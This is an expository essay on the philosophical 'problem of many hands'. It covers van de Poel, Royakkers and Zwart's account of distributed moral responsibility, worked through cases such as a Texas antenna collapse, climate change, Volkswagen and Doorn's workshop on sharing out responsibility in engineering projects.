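# The problem of many hands: van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart on distributed responsibility

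## The problem and the meanings of responsibility behind it

The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to a harm, such as an industrial accident or a failed public policy, and it can seem right to hold the group morally responsible but unfair to hold any one member responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem in 1980, writing about public officials. Philosophers at the Dutch technical universities of Delft and Eindhoven later studied it in a joint project, and van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart (2015) set out the resulting account in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*. Much of their work involves separating the different meanings of the word "responsible".

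### A tower in Texas and a problem about officials

*Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (Doorn, 2011) opens with an accident. Doorn takes the description almost word for word from a teaching case for engineering students at Texas A&M University. In 1982 a Texan television station commissioned a new tower with an antenna. Antenna Engineering, Inc., a local firm of moderate size, designed and made the antenna. A smaller firm, Riggers, Inc., agreed to hoist it up the tower in sections and bolt them together. Riggers had approved the plans, including the hoisting lugs to which the lifting cables attach, and the work went smoothly until the last section arrived. Microwave baskets on the side of that section got in the way of the cables when it turned upright.

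Antenna Engineering refused all three of Riggers' requests. It would not help with a redesign or let Riggers take the baskets off for the lift. It had allowed their removal on an earlier job, where nobody had put them back properly and the liability had fallen on Antenna Engineering. Riggers then devised an extension to the lifting lug without consulting an engineer and asked Antenna Engineering to look over the plans. Antenna Engineering refused because commenting could make it liable if something went wrong. During the lift the bolts on the extension failed, the antenna collapsed and five people died. Tests later showed that the bolts had half the shear strength they should have had, and an analysis of Riggers' calculations showed that Riggers had underestimated the stress in them by a factor of seven. The bolt manufacturer, facing a lawsuit, settled out of court to avoid bad publicity,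 while Antenna Engineering and Riggers lost no money.

Some of the responsibility is easy to assign, such as the manufacturer's for weak bolts. Doorn finds it unclear who, if anyone, is responsible for the accident as a whole, and she takes this to be an instance of Thompson's problem. Thompson was writing about government departments, where many officials at different levels contribute in different ways to a decision. An outsider who wants to hold someone responsible for the result may find nobody who independently formed the policy and carried it out. Thompson was arguing against a picture, common in writing on political ethics, of the lone leader who gathers the facts, agonises and acts. He returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), which deals with complex organisations generally and appeared in a volume co-edited by Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft.

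Thompson's wording leaves open what kind of problem this is. According to Doorn's report, Michael Davis, who works on engineering ethics, distinguishes two problems. The first is not knowing who contributed what, which mostly troubles outsiders, since insiders generally know very well. The second arises when we know everyone's contribution and still cannot say who is responsible for the outcome. Davis calls this the problem of many causes and does not think it is serious, because each person remains responsible for his or her own contribution. Helen Nissenbaum and Mark Bovens take it more seriously. They hold that the conditions under which we hold individuals responsible do not carry over easily to collective action, so we need a different conception of responsibility. Davis's answer covers much of the tower case, since it makes the manufacturer responsible for the bolts and Riggers responsible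 for the calculation. The two sides disagree about whether those shares add up to responsibility for five deaths.

Doorn wrote her thesis under Ibo van de Poel at Delft, with funding from NWO, the Dutch research council. Her colleagues on what she calls "our responsibility project" included Lambèr Royakkers of Eindhoven, Sjoerd Zwart, Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist and Tiago de Lima. In her acknowledgments, she thanks the "formal guys" among them for trying to make the group's concepts clear. Van de Poel and Doorn also edited *Moral Responsibility in Technology and Engineering*, a ten-article issue of the journal *Science and Engineering Ethics*. The 2015 book has three names on the cover but six contributors. Van de Poel writes the first two chapters, on responsibility and on the problem of many hands, and de Lima and Royakkers put both into formal logic in the third. Zwart then writes about networks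 of organisations, Doorn about a fair procedure for distributing responsibility, and Nihlén Fahlquist about responsibility as a virtue.

### Nine meanings of one word

Saying that Riggers was responsible for the collapse might mean that the firm caused it, had the job of carrying out the lift, deserves blame or should pay. Van de Poel distinguishes nine such meanings. Most of the examples in the table are his, but those for capacity and accountability are additions.

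| Responsibility as | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Descriptive** | | |
| Cause | Being the cause | The earthquake is responsible for a hundred deaths |
| Task | Having the task | The train driver is responsible for driving the train |
| Authority | Being in charge | She is responsible for the project |
| Capacity | Being able to reflect on consequences, form intentions and act on a deliberate choice | A healthy adult has this ability and an infant does not |
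| **Normative, forward-looking** | | |
| Virtue | The disposition to act responsibly | He is a responsible person |
| Obligation | The obligation to see to it that something is the case | The driver is responsible for the passengers' safety |
| **Normative, backward-looking** | | |
| Accountability | The obligation to account for one's actions and their outcomes | Whoever calculated the bolt stress owes an explanation of the figures |
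| Blameworthiness | The appropriateness of blame | He is responsible for the car accident |
| Liability | The obligation to remedy a situation or compensate for it | She is liable to pay damages |

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four conceptions of responsibility in 1968 (role, cause, liability and capacity), and later writers added to them. Van de Poel's list divides mainly into descriptive and normative conceptions. We use the word descriptively when we state a fact, such as that a certain man drives the train, and normatively when we evaluate an agent or prescribe something to him. The descriptive conceptions have close normative counterparts, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. In van de Poel's example, Adolf Eichmann had the task of getting Jews transported to the concentration camps effectively. This did not give him a moral obligation to do so, and because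 the transports served an immoral plan, he may even have had an obligation to make sure they failed. Capacity and virtue differ in a similar way, since a person may be fully able to act responsibly but seldom do so.

Most of the nine meanings have the form "i is responsible for φ", where i is an agent and φ is an action, an outcome, a task or an area of authority. Often the formula should also include whom i is responsible to, since an engineer, for example, owes different things to a client and to the public. Capacity and virtue are exceptions because they are properties of an agent, and we can call someone responsible in either sense without saying for what. Van de Poel admits that the labels "forward-looking" and "backward-looking" are a little rough. Someone who is liable for past damage, for example, still has to pay for it in the future.

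Any of these responsibilities may be based on the law, an organisation's rules or morality. After the tower fell, the bolt manufacturer was held legally liable, while the division of labour had made the job Riggers' own. Antenna Engineering had broken neither the law nor its contract. Doorn nevertheless thinks there is more to say about that firm's moral responsibility, because it could have reviewed the design or allowed the baskets to be removed, and either would probably have prevented the accident. The whole of the Dutch account also concerns moral responsibility.

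Van de Poel and his co-authors describe three ways an agent can come to have a moral obligation of this kind, based on consequentialism (the view that right action depends on how good the consequences are), deontology and virtue ethics. They say that consequentialism specifies which states of affairs are desirable but not who should bring them about, so it needs a further principle for distributing the work. That principle may itself be consequentialist and assign the work to the agent in the best position to act, or it may be of some other kind. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks this misrepresents consequentialism, for two reasons. A consequentialist who adopts a non-consequentialist principle is no longer a consequentialist, unless the principle is only a rule of thumb that leads to better results in the long run. And the agent best placed to do something is not necessarily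 obliged to do it, since that agent might do more good elsewhere.

The second point is plainly correct. Even if Antenna Engineering's designers were the people best able to check the lug, a consequentialist would still want to know what else they had to do that week. The first point seems to be more an objection to the label than to the proposal. Ranking outcomes by their value and sharing out duties by fairness is a workable mixed view, but it should not be called consequentialism. The reviewer suspects that the authors really wanted practical principles for organisations, and calls the discussion misleading if so.

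### When blame is fair

Philosophers have studied blameworthiness more than any other meaning of responsibility. In *Risk and Responsibility*, Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist (2013) list five conditions for it that recur in the literature. The agent must be a moral agent, capable of acting responsibly; must be causally involved in the action or outcome; must have done something wrong; must have acted freely, without being compelled by anyone or anything; and must have known, or could reasonably have known, what would result and that it was undesirable. The conditions of freedom and knowledge go back to Aristotle.

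Large undertakings give each participant a chance to fall short of at least one of these, and the tower shows how.

Moral agency is the hardest condition to deny, since everyone who took part was presumably a competent adult. At most, one could treat the condition as relative to a task or role and say that a rigger without engineering training lacked the capacity to judge the load on a bolt, much as a person can be a responsible parent and an irresponsible engineer.

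Causation is harder to establish than it looks. The people at Antenna Engineering never worked on the lug extension. They only refused to act, and whether a refusal causes what it fails to prevent is an old dispute. Someone at the bolt manufacturer could argue that the weak steel may have made no difference, because the stress was seven times higher than Riggers had calculated and even sound bolts would have sheared unless the design had a safety margin of seven or more.

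The manager who would not allow the baskets to be removed escapes blame under the wrongdoing condition. He kept to the contract and had had a bad experience before. Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist recognise two ways of doing wrong by exposing others to risk without intending harm. A reckless agent knows that a risk is unacceptable and exposes others to it anyway, while a negligent agent is unaware of the risk but should and could have known about it. Neither description obviously fits a manager who declined to give an opinion on another firm's plans, although one may think worse of him for declining.

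Lack of freedom might excuse a crew member whose employer told him to go ahead, but it hardly excuses whoever ran Riggers, who could have stopped the job or paid an outside engineer. As for knowledge, nobody at the firm seems to have known about the error in the calculation, and nobody could have seen without a test that the bolts were at half strength. But Riggers did ask for a review, so it had some idea that its own check might not be enough. Going ahead without one looks like negligence by whoever made that decision.

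So the tower may not be a pure example, because someone may have been responsible even though it was hard to see who. How often nobody is responsible depends partly on how strictly we read the five conditions. If each is necessary, failing to meet one clears a person completely, and in a large organisation one member after another can be cleared this way. Davis proposes treating the conditions instead as reasons for holding someone responsible, which still count when they are only partly present. A person who falls short on one condition may then still bear some of the blame, and cases in which nobody is to blame become rarer. There is also disagreement about what the conditions require, for example whether a free agent must have been able to act otherwise.

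### The 2015 definition

Van de Poel and his co-authors narrow Thompson's phrase. They define the problem of many hands as occurring when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of its members morally responsible for it (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). If the collective is not responsible either, the outcome is a misfortune, or at least a different problem. If one member is responsible after all, it is an ordinary case of individual responsibility that was hard to investigate, and the tower may be such a case. The word "reasonably" still allows for ignorance, because when nobody can find out who did what, it may be unreasonable to hold any particular person responsible, even if somebody is.

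"Responsible" has five normative meanings, and putting each into the definition gives a different version of the problem. A group may deserve blame when no member does. It may owe an account of what happened, or compensation to the victims, that no member owes personally. It may have an obligation to prevent a harm that no member is obliged to prevent. The fifth version, for virtue, fits the definition less well, because virtue is a property of an agent and isn't tied to an outcome. In practice, one version can be solved while another remains. The settlement in Texas established who would pay without resolving who was to blame.

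The forward-looking versions of the problem are easy to overlook. Doorn remarks that nearly everyone before her had treated the problem as a search for the wrongdoer. In her working definition, the problem is how people can agree on who is responsible for dealing with a technology's possible bad effects. She prefers this definition because engineers, according to Davis, are keen to report errors so that nobody repeats them, but much less interested in discussing blame.

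Van de Poel and Nihlén Fahlquist give two reasons why the problem has become more pressing. People now do more things in groups, and they can control more of what used to be left to fate. For example, somebody may be to blame for a missing earthquake warning system or for buildings that could not withstand the shock, even though nobody is to blame for the earthquake itself. They also point out that a group can do harm without anyone being ignorant. In a tragedy of the commons, each user of a shared resource, such as a pasture, acts rationally as an individual by using as much as possible, and together the users exhaust it. These users have no organisation or common plan, so they are at most a very loose collective.

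It therefore matters what counts as a collective, and the book recognises three kinds. The most familiar is an organised group, such as Riggers, Inc. The second consists of people acting jointly to pursue a collective aim, such as a crew lifting a section of antenna into place. The third, the occasional collection, has no collective aim. Its members form a collective only in the sense that we can reasonably expect them to organise or act jointly to avoid harm or do good. The users of the pasture would qualify, and so might the people whose emissions change the climate.

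The notion of a collective aim therefore has to separate the third kind of group from the other two, and van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart try to keep it modest by not positing a group mind. A collective aim exists in the heads of individuals, but its content may be "irreducibly collective" because it refers to things that people can achieve only together. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews fairly complains that one can take this in a trivial way or in a much more robust one, and that the three do not explain which they mean. The aim of hoisting a heavy antenna section is collective in the trivial sense because nobody can hoist it alone. A stronger claim would be that even a complete list of what each crew member means to do could not capture the crew's aim. The trivial sense is enough for sorting groups into kinds, but it helps much less with the first half of the definition.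 If a group's aim is no more than the matching aims of its members, it is hard to see what we could hold the group responsible for once we had excused every one of them.

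## Whether a group can be responsible when no member is

This difficulty is greater with climate change, because the people who cause it do not even have matching aims. Van de Poel and his colleagues used climate change as their test case in a 2012 paper, when they were still working out how to define the problem of many hands.

### Climate change and the Sunday driver

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong discusses the example of someone who goes for a drive on a fine Sunday just for pleasure. The driver is a competent adult, acts freely and knows that exhaust gases warm the planet, and so meets three of the five conditions for blame. The other two are causation and wrongdoing, and Piazza (2021) explains in *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change* why individual emitters seem to fail both. One person's emissions are neither necessary nor sufficient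 for global warming. The driver intends no harm, and because warming emerges only past a threshold, we cannot simply divide the damage into individual harms and assign one to each driver. The philosopher Baylor Johnson adds that cutting one's own use of a shared resource has no reasonable prospect of success, since most people will not hold back without some organised assurance that others will too. If staying at home would have achieved nothing, it is hard to say what the driver did wrong.

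Humanity as a whole could prevent climate change, and bringing it about is wrong. It is more doubtful that humanity is an agent, and Piazza counts it as one only so far as it coordinates. The 2015 book sets a lower standard for what it calls an occasional collection, requiring only that we can reasonably expect its members to organise. In 2015, van de Poel told Quartz for its article *When a company does something wrong, how should we decide* that no individual is responsible "for all of climate change" but that as a group we are. The word "all" leaves open that each of us may be responsible for a little of it, which is close to what Davis would say.

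Even if nobody is to blame for past emissions, somebody may have an obligation to reduce future ones. That obligation depends on what each agent can still achieve, not on past wrongdoing, so the driver's innocence is no defence. Piazza concludes that individuals have no forward-looking responsibility either, because one person's restraint is still useless. But we could ask people to do other things besides restrain themselves. If restraint fails for lack of assurances, somebody who can help create them, for instance by negotiating a treaty or voting for a carbon tax, may have an obligation to do so. Governments are far better placed to do this than motorists.

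The 2012 definition allows for this. Van de Poel and his colleagues define the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that we may consider morally problematic. Whether it is problematic depends on why we are distributing responsibility. In Quartz, van de Poel writes that assigning responsibility after a group has done wrong can help give the victims justice, deter people from doing the same again, and make clear which rules a community wants to live by. If flooded islanders want compensation, a fund can pay them even though nobody is to blame, so under the 2012 definition the gap in blame need not be problematic. If we blame people to deter them, excusing every motorist is a problem because they will all go on driving. If we want to prevent the next flood, the problematic gap is a missing obligation to prevent it.

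A writer for E-International Relations quotes the 2012 paper as concluding that "nobody is (in some sense) responsible for climate change" and rejects its reasoning, partly on the grounds that it leads to paralysis. The objection works only if we ignore the qualifier "in some sense", because many people can have a responsibility to act even if nobody deserves blame.

A drawback of the definition is that two people can agree about who emitted what and who is responsible in which sense, and still disagree about whether there is a problem of many hands, because they disagree about the purpose of blame. The 2015 definition is easier to apply in this respect, because we need only establish whether the collective is responsible and whether any member is.

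### Volkswagen and scattered knowledge

Volkswagen's employees, unlike the world's motorists, belonged to an organisation with a chain of command. Its chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned soon after the company's cheating on emissions came to light in September 2015. He accepted responsibility but denied wrongdoing. Quartz asked whether it was fair for him to take all the blame. Van de Poel answered that it depends on how strictly we read the conditions of knowledge and causation.

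An organisation can also divide up knowledge so that no member knows enough to foresee a harm. Van de Poel and his co-authors write in the book that a harm may be foreseeable "at the collective level" when none of the individuals could reasonably foresee it. Suppose an engineer knows that a valve sticks in freezing weather, and a planner in another building knows that the plant will run all winter. Neither can foresee the accident, but anyone who had both pieces of information could. The group therefore meets the knowledge condition for responsibility even though neither member does.

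This explains some industrial accidents better than it explains Volkswagen. Volkswagen's cheating on the test was deliberate, and whoever designed it knew what it was for. Quartz concludes that individual employees may not be responsible although as a group they are entirely blameworthy, which is too generous to those employees. There may still be a gap in responsibility among managers, if several each knew too little to recognise the fraud but together knew enough to stop it. In either case, Winterkorn could be legally accountable as head of the company. Quartz recommends that companies have clearer lines of power and communication.

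### Knowing, being able and being obliged

Royakkers, de Lima and colleagues formalized these ideas in several versions of a logic published between 2010 and 2019. They wanted to check that van de Poel's definitions are consistent and to show exactly how accountability, blameworthiness and obligation are related. They began with coalition epistemic dynamic logic, a formal language for describing what agents know and what groups of them can bring about.

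In a logic of this kind, we describe possible situations and how people's actions lead from one to another. An agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. A group knows what follows from pooling its members' knowledge, so it can rule out a situation if any member can. In this sense, the engineer and the planner together know that the valve will stick.

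Ability is harder to define, because an agent may have an action available that would bring something about, whatever anyone else does, without knowing which action it is. For example, a stranger could open a locked safe by dialling the right combination, but we would not blame him for leaving it shut, since he does not know the combination. The logic therefore also has to cover knowing how. It includes obligation too. Roughly, an agent is blameworthy for a harm if he had an obligation to prevent it, knew how to and did not. One version, written for organisations, also describes who has power over whom and who coordinates with whom, because this affects how people delegate tasks and pass on information.

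The same definitions apply to groups. The problem of many hands occurs when the formula for responsibility is true of the group and false of every member. The logic therefore classifies a person or group as either responsible or not. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) object that it cannot directly express counterfactuals or probabilities. Someone whose action would probably have prevented a harm, but at great personal sacrifice, is hard to put in either category.

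### Three passersby and a beam

In *Being implicated*, Björnsson (2021) describes a case modelled on examples by the philosopher Virginia Held. A house collapses in an earthquake, and a beam crushes a man's leg and pins him to the floor. Three passersby hear his cries, but the site looks dirty and the weather is unpleasant, so they all walk on and the man dies. Any two of them could have moved the beam and taken him to hospital in time, but none of them could have helped him alone.

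*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) defines a coalition as blameworthy for an outcome if the outcome happened and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it. By this test, each pair of passersby and the group of three are to blame for the death, but no individual is. *An Epistemic Logic of Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2020) counts only minimal coalitions, those that needed every member to be able to prevent the outcome. That excludes the group of three and leaves the three pairs. If we can reasonably hold a pair responsible, this is a problem of many hands as the 2015 book defines it.

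We may not be able to blame even a pair of passersby, because Naumov and Tao's 2020 definition also requires a coalition to have known that it had a strategy and what the strategy was. In Björnsson's story, the passersby are unaware of each other and none goes near enough to see the beam. Even their pooled knowledge does not include the fact that the man needs two people to lift something off him. On a strict reading, then, no pair is to blame. We can avoid this result by counting what the passersby would have learned if they had answered the cries, but then each of them was already at fault for not finding out.

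Björnsson thinks all three are responsible for the death itself, meaning that they should feel guilty about it and that others may be indignant with them over it. The man died because the three of them did not care enough, and each person's indifference is part of that explanation, though none explains the death on its own. It matters that the others were at fault too. In Björnsson's contrasting case, Adam knowingly tips a little toxic solvent into a lake, while a large group of people, wrongly told by a reliable source that it is harmless, tip in enough to kill the fish many times over. Adam is reckless, but Björnsson thinks he is not responsible for the dead fish. Björnsson treats climate change like the beam case, holding that those who knew about it and did nothing are each implicated in the threat.

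### Dividing the blame

The computer scientists Friedenberg and Halpern instead give each person a numerical degree of blame. They start with an example in which a hundred fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if ten or more of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had earlier defined an agent's blame by how much he thought he could change the probability of the outcome and what he would have had to give up to do so. Under that definition, each fisherman's blame is close to zero, although the group is clearly to blame.

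Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate the group's blameworthiness first. They work out the most that the group could have lowered the probability of the harm by coordinating, then reduce that figure according to how difficult coordinating would have been. Fishermen get little blame if they had no common language, which would have made coordinating very difficult, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing.

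To divide the total among the members, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, a formula from the theory of cooperative games. It is the only method that meets three requirements:

- The members' shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Renaming the members changes nothing.
- If a person adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as in another, that person's share is at least as large in the first scenario.

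They do not discuss the beam, but we can use it as an illustration. Assume that the man was certain to die without help, that any two passersby were certain to save him if they tried, that one alone could not affect his chances, and that coordinating would have taken no effort. A group of one passerby then has a blameworthiness of 0, and a group of two or three has a blameworthiness of 1. Now imagine the three joining a rescue party one at a time. Whoever joins second makes the rescue possible and adds 1, while the others add nothing. There are six possible orders, and each passerby comes second in two of them, so each gets a third of the blame. If coordinating had taken enough effort to reduce the group's blameworthiness to 0.6, each would get 0.2.

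The method can also show differences that a yes-or-no test would miss. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that votes down a bill although everyone agrees that it should pass. They calculate a blameworthiness of 0.073 for a member who would have had to give up a lot to change her vote, and 0.120 for a member with the same beliefs who would have had to give up less. The group's blameworthiness is 0.390 in both cases.

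None of this refutes the Dutch account, because Friedenberg and Halpern assume the point in dispute. They require the members' shares of blame to add up to the group's, so a blameworthy group cannot consist of blameless members. They acknowledge that the philosopher David Cooper would probably reject this requirement. Cooper compares collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the way the ingredients combine, so we cannot say how much each one contributed. Friedenberg and Halpern's method also produces implausibly small shares in large groups. A hundred fishermen in identical positions would get at most a hundredth of the blame each, and the Sunday driver's share of the blame for climate change would be almost nothing.

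### Do such gaps exist?

Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that philosophers have been "too quick" to conclude that a group can be responsible when no individual is. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if he chose autonomously, his conduct was a causal factor in it and he had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise.

Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart count an action as a causal factor if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. This test counts more actions as causes than asking whether the person could have prevented the outcome. In their example, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger when two would have been enough. None of the three was needed, but each belongs to a pair that was sufficient, and neither member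 of that pair could have lifted the trunk alone. So all three helped to cause the rescue.

By the same test, every passerby in the beam example is a cause of the man's death. He dies if any two of them walk on, so each passerby's omission was a necessary part of a pair that was sufficient to kill him.

Braham and van Hees also change what it means to have an alternative. A person needs an option that would have made him less likely to be a cause of the outcome, even if the outcome would have happened anyway. They describe two snipers who shoot the same victim at the same moment. The first could not have saved the victim, because the second would still have shot, but he could have avoided being one of the killers. The option must also be one that we can reasonably demand. A driver who gives up his car at gunpoint is not responsible for the bank robbery in which the thief uses it. We can reasonably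 demand that people get dirty to help an injured man, so all three passersby are responsible for his death.

The argument also applies to the tragedy of the commons. Braham and van Hees hold all the herders responsible for the ruined pasture as long as each could reasonably have grazed fewer animals and each one's grazing was part of some set of actions sufficient to ruin it. They treat climate change as the same kind of problem.

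They also examine a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit in which three workers decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. The workers vote on each of three questions and buy the device if a majority says yes to each.

| Question | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the danger serious? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, by majority |
| Would the device work? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, by majority |
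| Is the loss of pay bearable? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, by majority |
| Should they give up the pay? | No | No | No | Yes, under the rules |

The workers buy the device although all of them think they should not. Pettit says that their spouses can blame the group but none of its members. Braham and van Hees reply that this depends on a question he has left out, whether a worker may vote against his beliefs to get the result he favours. If he may, each worker could have voted no on every question and avoided helping to cause the purchase, so all are responsible. If honesty forbids this, Pettit is right that no member is responsible.

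So Braham and van Hees's own theory allows for gaps, as they later say outright in *Voids or Fragmentation*. In one example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. One goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central. Neither is responsible for their failure to meet, since neither had an option that made it less likely. They also prove that, for a large class of situations, a procedure that gives no single person all the power can rule out such gaps only if it allows different people to be responsible for different features of the result. When a committee hires a male theorist, for example, one member may be responsible for the choice of a theorist and another for the choice of a man.

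This is close to Davis's view that nobody is excused just because an outcome has many causes. We know exactly what each passerby did, and Davis would hold each of them responsible for walking on.

The Dutch authors can reply that Braham and van Hees assume complete information. Everyone in their models knows what each combination of actions would lead to and is uncertain only about what the others will do. That excludes cases like the valve, where the engineer and the planner may both be causes of the accident but neither could have foreseen it. Davis's answer does not help much either, because each is responsible for a contribution that was not faulty. A critic might say that somebody should have made sure the two talked. The gap closes if that was a manager's job, since the manager is then responsible, but it remains if it was nobody's job.

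Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart can also appeal to the word "reasonably" in their definition. Braham and van Hees do not measure how responsible anyone is, so a Sunday driver who meets their conditions is responsible for climate change, just as a coal mine owner is. It may be unreasonable to hold somebody responsible for so large an outcome because of so small a contribution. This reply is much weaker in the case of the beam, where only three people were involved and helping would have taken very little effort. Once we consider what they should have found out, it seems quite reasonable to hold each of them responsible for the death.

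Braham and van Hees deal only with responsibility for what has already happened. While the man is still alive, no passerby can be obliged to lift the beam, because none can lift it alone. If they can see one another, somebody has to call the others over, but the situation doesn't determine which of them should do it.

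## Ways of sharing out responsibility in advance

People who develop a technology together can decide beforehand who is responsible for what, whereas chance passersby cannot settle in advance which of them will call the others over. Deciding this early also makes it easier to place blame later, because someone who was clearly obliged to prevent a harm and knew how to do it has little excuse for leaving it to others. The last three chapters of *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* discuss this kind of prevention.

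### A risk that everyone left to someone else

Doorn thinks that research and development especially needs such arrangements. Teams from several organisations often work without a strict hierarchy, so each can easily assume that another is dealing with a problem. The harm may appear only when people use the product, as it did with asbestos, and the law often lags behind. But acting early is difficult because, as David Collingridge argued in 1980, a technology is easiest to control when we know least about its effects, and by the time we know them, control has become slow and expensive. One response is to have ethicists work alongside a research team while the design can still change.

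Doorn and Nihlén Fahlquist describe what ethicists found in a Dutch project to develop a new sewage reactor. The treated water might contain unwanted substances that no law yet regulated. The future users thought this risk belonged in the research phase, while most of the researchers assigned it to a phase for which they were not responsible. Both groups considered the risk negligible because they assumed, though nobody had shown it, that the reactor worked biologically much like a conventional plant. After the ethicists raised the matter, the consultancy firm and the university in the project applied for money to investigate the risk.

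No harm had occurred in the sewage project, so there was nobody to blame. The team as a whole should have dealt with the risk, but no member had taken on the obligation, which makes this a forward-looking problem of many hands. Doorn calls a distribution of responsibilities complete if each relevant moral issue is assigned to at least one person. A distribution can be incomplete because nobody has thought of an issue, or because everyone expects someone else to deal with it, as happened in this project.

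Doorn and Nihlén Fahlquist offer four tentative guidelines for filling such gaps:

- Give a responsibility only to someone who has the ability, resources and power to carry it out.
- If several people could do it, choose the one who is best equipped.
- Interfere as little as possible with that person's other work in the project.
- Interfere as little as possible with that person's commitments outside the project.

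The biotechnologists were best equipped to study the emissions, but without extra funding they might have had to neglect more important research. The last two guidelines partly answer the objection that the person best able to do something might do more good elsewhere.

### Agreeing on tasks without agreeing on reasons

People can accept these guidelines and still disagree about what makes someone responsible. In a team working on a risky technology, one member might think every researcher should look out for every risk, because everybody must prevent harm. Another might find it unfair to burden researchers with remote risks outside their field and prefer to leave those to a specialist. Doorn traces such disputes to different moral theories. Some people ask whether a person deserves to be responsible, others ask whether those exposed to a risk have consented to it, and consequentialists ask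 which arrangement will work best. She treats all these views as legitimate because nobody has conclusively refuted the theories behind them. A vote could be unfair to people with minority views, so she looks for a procedure that all sides can accept.

She adapts one from John Rawls, the American political philosopher, who wanted to know how citizens with conflicting religions and philosophies could accept the same basic institutions. Rawls distinguished three levels of moral belief: judgments about particular cases, general principles, and background theories such as utilitarianism. A person compares these beliefs and revises whichever fit badly until they support one another. Rawls called the result a wide reflective equilibrium, "wide" because it includes background theories as well as judgments and principles.

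Two people can reach different equilibria that have something in common. A Kantian and a utilitarian, for example, might both support freedom of religion for their own reasons. Rawls called this shared part an overlapping consensus. It differs from a bargain, in which someone accepts terms they think wrong because they need something in return or are too weak to refuse.

Rawls sought agreement on principles of justice, whereas Doorn applies the idea to a list of tasks. The two researchers might both accept that a specialist should assess remote risks while everyone else reports anything suspicious, the first because this prevents harm and the second because it divides the work fairly. Doorn considers the arrangement justified if it fits each person's own equilibrium. Only the person concerned can judge whether it fits, so an ethicist can raise a neglected issue but cannot declare the distribution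 fair on everyone's behalf.

Van de Poel and Zwart proposed two conditions for such an agreement in 2010, and Doorn adopts both. The first is that everyone with a reasonable stake must take part or have their interests represented, and people must feel free to raise unwelcome arguments. The second is that participants must learn to see other people's moral views as legitimate, though they need not give up their own.

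### Eight people and eight tasks

Doorn tried the procedure in a Dutch project called ALwEN (Ambient Living with Embedded Networks), which was developing a prototype system to monitor patients at home with sensors on the body and around the house. The project members used the example of a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung disease. The project included four universities, two industrial research institutes, a clinical research centre and a consortium of twelve small and medium-sized firms. Doorn followed it from September 2008 to August 2010 and interviewed 13 of its members.

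The project had made "social acceptance" one of its goals without clearly defining it. In the interviews, the technical researchers treated it as something for experts to determine, by which they meant the clinical researchers and perhaps an ethicist. The clinical researchers thought a system was acceptable if the intended users used it. Doorn observed that the technical researchers seemed to be waiting for instructions on how to achieve acceptance, while the clinical researchers seemed unaware of what the sensors could do.

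In October 2009, eight project members met for a workshop in which they could contribute anonymously on individual laptops. Doorn had drawn up eight "moral tasks" from the interviews. These included listing the system's risks, setting its security requirements, dealing with legal questions about patients' data and making sure the system didn't interfere with everyday life. Each participant assigned the tasks to parts of the project, such as software research or clinical experimentation, or could say that a task lay outside it. They then discussed their disagreements and assigned the tasks again.

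Before the workshop, the participants completed a 20-statement questionnaire that the psychologist Donelson Forsyth developed to measure people's ethical outlook. One of its two scales measures idealism, the belief that the right action can always bring about good consequences without harm. The other measures how far someone judges by the circumstances of a case rather than by universal moral rules. In Forsyth's terms, absolutists are idealists who rely on rules, and situationists are idealists who go by circumstances. Subjectivists also go by circumstances but accept that some harm may be unavoidable. Exceptionists follow rules but allow exceptions for practical reasons. No participant was mainly an exceptionist.

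Doorn compared these outlooks with the arguments people used and with the part of the project to which they gave primary responsibility.

| Main outlook | People | Typical argument | Where they placed primary responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutist | 4 | Is the workload fair? | Clinical experimentation (3 people); software research (1) |
| Situationist | 3 | What about the users? | Clinical experimentation (1); project management and clinical experimentation (1); project management or outside the project (1) |
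| Subjectivist | 1 | Who can do it best? | Project management |

The subjectivist wanted to build something that worked before paying more attention to ethics. One of the situationists kept asking, "Where is the customer?" People with the same outlook tended to argue similarly, but Doorn found their outlook did not predict where they would put the tasks. She concludes that people can agree on who should do what even if they disagree about the reasons, as her use of Rawls requires.

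Neither finding is secure, because there were only eight participants. The account of how subjectivists argue rests on one person, and Doorn classified the arguments herself, although she checked her interpretation with three of the participants. The figures also don't rule out a link between outlook and distribution. Three of the four absolutists chose clinical experimentation, and a larger group might have shown whether this was a pattern or a coincidence.

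### Whether they had really agreed

The participants first scattered the tasks across the project. After the discussion, their views converged on project management and the clinical partners, and they assigned few tasks to anyone outside the project. They also agreed that the project should move from basic research towards laboratory and clinical experiments. Soon afterwards, project members met to discuss what clinical experiments would require, and in the first half of 2010 they prepared real-life trials. This gives Doorn some evidence that the workshop changed people's actions as well as their stated views.

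Doorn does not claim that the participants reached a full overlapping consensus. Some took the result to mean that ethics was a joint effort, while others thought it was mainly for the management or the clinical partners to organise. The workshop did not produce a clear list of who would do what, which is a serious gap by Doorn's own standard of completeness, since the problem began with a joint effort that nobody in particular had to organise. One participant had noticed part of the difficulty and said that the managers needed a mandate to delegate responsibilities.

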